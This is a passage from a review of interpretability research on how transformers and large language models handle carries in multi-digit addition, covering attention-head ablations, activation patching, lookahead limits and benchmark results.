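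The final MLP no longer had a clear role in adding the carried one. Removing it reduced accuracy on all kinds of sums, except on digits that needed a carried one in the three new columns. In those columns, the MLP seems to correct digits that should not receive a one, which is nearly the opposite of its role in the three-digit networks. The leading direction in its weights still separated neurons by whether a carry was due, so carry information was still present there.

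Fine-tuning gave similar results. Kruthoff took the unprimed network from epoch 500 and trained it for 50 epochs on 500 six-digit sums alone. It reached 0.94 on six digits and 0.97 on three, and again removing the final MLP did not specifically harm carrying. The overall size of the weights changed by only 0.2%. Kruthoff takes this as a sign that the network reused what it already had, but the evidence is weak because weights can change a good deal without changing their overall size. Better evidence is that the staircases were clearer after fine-tuning and in much the same places as before.

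These scores are also weak evidence about long carry chains, because only about 1.3% of six-digit sums have a carry that passes through two or more nines. A primed network could get all of those sums wrong and still reach 0.93. Priming worked less well in decoder-only models, where even 500 examples raised six-digit accuracy only to 0.59 and lowered accuracy on three-digit sums.

Later methods handled much longer numbers by giving digits in the same place the same position label. McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (*Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, 2024) trained models on numbers of up to 20 digits, written with the units digit first, and reached up to 99% accuracy on 100-digit sums. *Position Coupling* (2024) reports near-perfect results up to 200 digits after training on up to 30. Cho, Cha and colleagues (*Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand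 Length and Count*, 2025) also had the model write out running totals, and went from ten numbers of ten digits in training to 30 numbers of 30 digits, with a median accuracy of at least 90%.

Multiplication needs carries larger than one. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) found that a small transformer multiplying four-digit numbers represents carries of up to 30 as angles on a ring. Patching the carries changed the answer as predicted in up to 84% of cases for one column.

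## Whether large language models carry in the same way

Large language models learn addition from ordinary text and have many more layers and heads than the networks described so far. Kruthoff looked for the same circuit in three models from 2023, each with about seven billion weights. Alpaca is a version of Meta's LLaMA trained to follow instructions, Llemma specialises in mathematics, and Zephyr is a chat model built on Mistral-7B.

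### Staircases in three 7B models

Each model added the same 1,000 pairs of random four-digit numbers. Kruthoff searched the attention patterns for full or partial staircases, listed the eight heads that showed them most often, and removed pairs of these heads until accuracy fell.

| Model | Accuracy | Heads with a staircase | Accuracy without two of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 0.33 | 164 | 0.17 |
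| Llemma | 0.87 | 190 | 0.30 |
| Zephyr | 0.85 | 239 | 0.34 or 0.35, depending on the pair |

The removed heads matter for addition, but these scores don't show that they matter for carrying. Kruthoff doesn't report corrected accuracy here, so the models may have failed to compute the column sums rather than the carries. Losing only the carries could explain the drop too, because about 83% of such sums have a carry out of the units, tens or hundreds. Kruthoff also didn't remove randomly chosen heads for comparison.

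Llemma's residual stream resembles that of the small networks. From about layer 15, PCA separates column sums of ten or more from smaller ones. In layer 25, the MLP regroups the vectors at the third answer digit by whether a carried 1 must be added. Kruthoff didn't test whether later layers use this grouping.

### Two heads that fetch the carry

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested carrying more directly in *How do autoregressive transformers solve full addition?* They compared matched sums such as 35556 + 24442 = 59998 and 35556 + 24447 = 60003. In both, the three middle columns each add to nine, so the first digit of the answer depends on whether the units add to at least ten, which they do only in the second sum. In the simplest pairs, such as 44 + 24 = 68 and 44 + 28 = 72, any carry goes straight into the first digit, with no nines in between. The models they studied write the answer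 one digit at a time from left to right, so they must work out the carry before writing the first digit.

They then used activation patching. While the model processed the sum without a carry, they replaced what a single head reads from the changed digit with what it reads there in the sum with a carry. If the head transmits the carry, the first digit of the answer should go up by one. For direct carries in Mistral-7B, the most influential head raised the probability of the higher digit by 52 percentage points. With a single nine in between, the most influential head raised it by only 2 points.

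The heads that transmit direct carries attend to the two digits just to the right of the column the model is computing, and their attention moves with that column as the model writes the answer. Wang and colleagues blocked the top two heads from attending to those digits and measured accuracy on sums with a direct carry.

| Model | Accuracy | With the two heads cut | With random heads cut |
|---|---|---|---|
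| Mistral-7B | 99.2% | 34.8% | 97.0% |
| Llama2-7B | 91.2% | 17.5% | 88.9% |
| Gemma-7B | 99.3% | 1.5% | 96.8% |

When the answer changed, it became the sum without the carry in at least about 98% of cases. These heads are therefore specific to carrying, which Kruthoff had not shown.

Kruthoff had probably found the same heads. The top two heads in Llama2-7B are head 23 in layer 13 and head 15 in layer 15, the pair that Kruthoff removed from Llemma, a descendant of Llama 2. The top two in Mistral-7B are head 25 in layer 17 and head 30 in layer 20, and each belongs to one of the two pairs that Kruthoff found in Zephyr.

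Like Kruthoff's decision head, these heads bring in information from the column to the right. But removing them makes the language models leave out carried ones, whereas removing Kruthoff's head leads to surplus ones. Some of the difference may come from the method, since Kruthoff zeroed the head's whole output, while Wang and colleagues zeroed only the language model heads' attention to two digits.

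It is also unclear whether a late MLP adds the carried one, as one does in the small networks. Wang and colleagues found that MLPs affect the carry mainly by preparing what the heads later read. But they patched the MLPs at the input digits, so the experiment couldn't detect an MLP that adds the carried one at the positions where the model writes its answer.

### Carry chains

Accuracy drops on longer chains, and some of the remaining correct answers reflect a bias toward carrying or not carrying. When a carry had to pass through three nines, Gemma-7B answered 80.6% of the sums correctly, but it scored only 37.3% on the matching sums without a carry. Mistral-7B had the opposite bias, scoring 30.0% with the carry and 80.2% without it. If a model couldn't tell the two kinds of sum apart and made no other mistakes, its two scores would add up to 100%, whatever its bias. Gemma's add up to 118%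 and Mistral's to 110%.

Wang and colleagues partly repaired this with ordinary code outside the model, which worked out where each carry was due and strengthened or cut the heads' attention to match. Mistral-7B's accuracy on random 20-digit sums rose from 3% to 38%. Because the code did the hard part of working out the carries, the repair shows only that these heads can switch a carry on or off. Many long chains of carries still failed even when the code pointed the heads to the right column, so poor attention can't be the only problem.

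In *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025), Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann propose that these failures follow from a simple rule, in which a model predicts each carry from the next column to the right. If that column's digits are enough to determine the carry, the model uses that carry, and if they sum to nine, it guesses. The tens digits in 345 + 157 sum to nine, so the model should get the first digit of the answer right half the time.

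They tested the rule on three-digit sums, with 100 sums of each kind. The table gives the accuracy on the hundreds digit.

| Model | Tens add to nine, carry arrives | Tens add to nine, no carry | All other kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 77% | 71% | 100% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 68% | 75% | 96–99% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94% | 80% | 99–100% |

The models make errors where the rule predicts, but fewer than it predicts. If they were guessing, the first two columns would add up to about 100% in each row, but they add up to between 143% and 174%. Baeumel and colleagues attribute Gemma-2-9B's 94% to a tendency to carry when unsure, but such a tendency would also have pushed its score on the sums without a carry well below 80%. Some information about the units must therefore reach the hundreds digit. The lookahead seems to weaken after one column rather than stop.

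Fine-tuning can teach a model to carry through longer chains. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma2-2B on a mixture of sums, of which 30% had carry chains, 30% were similar but had no carry, and 40% were random. The model then got 99.7% right when the carry passed through three nines and 91.7% when it passed through nine. Two new attention heads had formed: a target head, which attends directly to the column where the carry starts, and a detection head, which is active while the model processes the second number and seems to direct the target head to that column. Removing either head cut accuracy on chains through three nines to between 52% and 55%, but left it at 100% on direct carries and chains through a single nine, so the old mechanism evidently still handles these shorter cases.

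The same two kinds of head appeared in a fine-tuned Llama2-7B. A target head picks out the column that decides the carry. Quirke and colleagues could not find a single head that did this in their small networks. Even with target heads, the fine-tuned model did not learn a general method, and its accuracy fell sharply on carry chains longer than those in training.

### Three digits in one token

Mistral and Gemma write each digit as a separate token, so at every step they need only the carry into the current column. Llama 3 writes up to three digits as a single token, so to answer 345 + 157 it has to compute both carries before it writes anything.

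Llama-3-8B scored at least 99% on every kind of three-digit sum from *The Lookahead Limitation*, including those with carries through a nine. On six-digit sums, where the answer took two tokens, the larger Llama-3-70B got the last digit of the first token right 67% of the time when a carry came directly from the next column, and 48% when the carry passed through a nine first. But it scored only 79% when there were no carries at all, so carrying explains only some of its errors.

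Three well-known accounts of arithmetic in language models don't describe a carrying step at all. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) summarise them in *Modular Arithmetic*:

- Nikankin and colleagues argue that models use a "bag of heuristics", many neurons that each respond to a simple pattern, such as a result between 200 and 290 or a result that leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 5.
- Lindsey and colleagues describe two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from Anthropic. One estimates the rough size of the answer and the other works out its last digit.
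- Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that models represent numbers on a helix, which combines a line for size with circles on which the numbers repeat, and add them by adding angles, as on a clock face.

All three can give exact answers to short sums without a separate carry. If a model estimates 345 + 157 as 499, with an error of less than 5, and computes the last digit as 2, only 502 fits. Enough overlapping heuristics can narrow the answer down in the same way. On a circle that repeats every 100 numbers, adding the angles for 47 and 25 gives the angle for 72, with the carry already included.

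*Addition in Four Movements* (2025), a layer-by-layer study of Llama-3-8B, counts Kruthoff's work and the helix as evidence for an algorithm, and the bag of heuristics as evidence against one. Some of the disagreement comes from the task. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI-rithmetic* that Nikankin and colleagues mainly studied Llama models giving the whole answer in one pass, as a single three-digit token. Satariyan and colleagues cite the same work as finding no part of the model dedicated to routing carries. That differs from Kruthoff's networks, but it is weak evidence about models that write 20 digits one by one. An estimate within 5 of a 20-digit sum would already need nearly every digit to be right.

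Models seem to process columns separately even when they produce the answer as a single token. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues looked for MLP neurons in Llama 3 and OLMo 2 that respond to the digits of one column. They then copied the activity of the units neurons from 261 + 512 = 773 into the run on 347 + 231 = 578. This was expected to change only the units digit, giving 573, and about half of such swaps in Llama-3-8B produced the expected answer. Many of the neurons they examined more closely followed simple rules of the kind Nikankin and colleagues describe. For example, one neuron in the units group responded to even results, and one in the hundreds group responded to results from 900 to 999. The heuristics may therefore be parts of a digit-by-digit method, although this analysis was small and exploratory.

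Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues also tested units digits that should produce a carry, by copying the activations of the units neurons from 347 + 415 = 762 into the run on 347 + 231. If these neurons also controlled the carry, the answer should have become 582, but the probability of 572, the result without the carry, rose much more. This fits Kruthoff's separation of column sums from carries. However, they had selected the neurons using only sums without carries, so a neuron that responds only to a carry would have been inactive during selection and hard to find.

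The same kind of swap did move a carry in Gemma-2-9B, which writes one digit at a time. *The Lookahead Limitation* reports that copying the tens neurons from 347 + 482 = 829 into the run on 347 + 231 = 578 raised the probability of a 6 in the hundreds place by 49 percentage points. When Gemma writes the hundreds digit, it needs the tens column only for the carry, whereas Llama 3 also has to write the tens digit in the same step.

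### The carry as an estimate

A model could also carry by estimating size. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) define a "carry potential" for each answer digit, which treats the column sums to its right as a decimal fraction:

Φ = *r*₁/10 + *r*₂/100 + *r*₃/1000 + …

Here *r*₁ is the sum of the next column to the right, *r*₂ the one after that, and so on. Rounding Φ down gives the carry. For the hundreds digit of 345 + 157, Φ is 0.9 + 0.12 = 1.02, so the carry is 1. For 345 + 154 it is 0.99, so the carry is 0.

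Wen and colleagues propose that a model estimates Φ with some random error and then rounds down, so mistakes should cluster where Φ is close to a whole number. They tested this on Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba, with 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. The mistakes did cluster there, and the best fit put the standard deviation of the random error at about 0.05. With that much noise, the model would get the carry into the hundreds wrong about 34% of the time for 345 + 157 and 42% of the time for 345 + 154. For 345 + 172, where Φ is 1.17, the error rate would be 0.03%.

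This would explain why the one-column lookahead is a fairly good but imperfect rule. When the digits in the next column sum to nine, Φ is always near 1, but how near varies. For 340 + 150, Φ is 0.90, two standard deviations below the threshold, so the model should usually get the sum right.

The carry was also the weakest part of the calculation. Wen and colleagues trained simple readouts to recover the column sum and the carry from the model's last layer, then combined the two to predict the answer digit with 86.7% accuracy. Substituting the true column sum raised accuracy to 90.5%, and substituting the true carry instead raised it to 96.0%.

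These readouts don't show that the model works out the carry as a separate step, because the answer digit is already present at the last layer, and it determines the carry when combined with the column sum. Wen and colleagues also changed the answer by pushing the model's vectors towards those for a higher carry, but those vectors also had a higher answer digit. The pattern of errors is better evidence for their account, though it doesn't identify which heads or MLPs produce the estimate.

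### Newer models

The strongest models of 2025 still made mistakes of this kind. Bie and colleagues asked models including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to add numbers of up to 100 digits and give only the answer. Accuracy fell as the numbers got longer. Most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors were "close carries", where the model carried from a column that totalled 9 or failed to carry from one that totalled 10. These totals include any carry from the right, so some of the errors may come from failing to pass a carry along several columns and others from misjudging a single column.

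The models seemed to make these errors more or less independently. If a model gets each close carry wrong with probability *p*, it answers a sum with *n* close carries correctly with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With an error rate of 2%, it would get about a quarter of the sums with 15 close carries wrong.

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro more often lined up the wrong digits. GPT-5 splits numbers into tokens of three digits from the left, so the last token is shorter unless the number's length is a multiple of three. It was more accurate when all the tokens had three digits. Multi-digit tokens aren't necessarily worse, however, because models that tokenize each digit separately misaligned numbers more often overall.

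By late 2026 the best models had become much more accurate. Mohsenvand (2026), in *Sketchpad*, gave ten language models 220 problems, all either sums of 10 to 1,000 digits or products of numbers with up to 20 digits. GPT-6.1 Sol solved 217, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 216 and Gemini 4 Argon solved 207. These three models made errors only on sums of 300 or 1,000 digits.

These scores don't measure how well the models add without written steps, because Mohsenvand allowed up to 32,768 tokens of output per problem. Several open models failed mainly by running out of tokens. A model that writes out each column and its carry can refer back to that text, so it doesn't need to work out a long chain of carries before writing the first digit. Mohsenvand, like Bie and colleagues, scored only the answers and didn't examine the models internally. Qwen3-4B, the newest model whose internal workings are described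 here, is far smaller than the models that scored highest on Mohsenvand's test.

Transformers can carry exactly without written steps. In *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026), an AI agent wrote an addition circuit directly into the weights of two small Qwen2.5 models. The circuit works like a carry-lookahead adder. The agent could run the modified models only on numbers of up to 12 digits, but in all ten sessions they correctly answered all 100 test sums at each length from 1 to 30 digits. Without the circuit, accuracy fell as the numbers grew, even after fine-tuning on the same practice material. The unmodified models' failures on long sums therefore reflect what they learned in training, not a limit of the architecture at these lengths.
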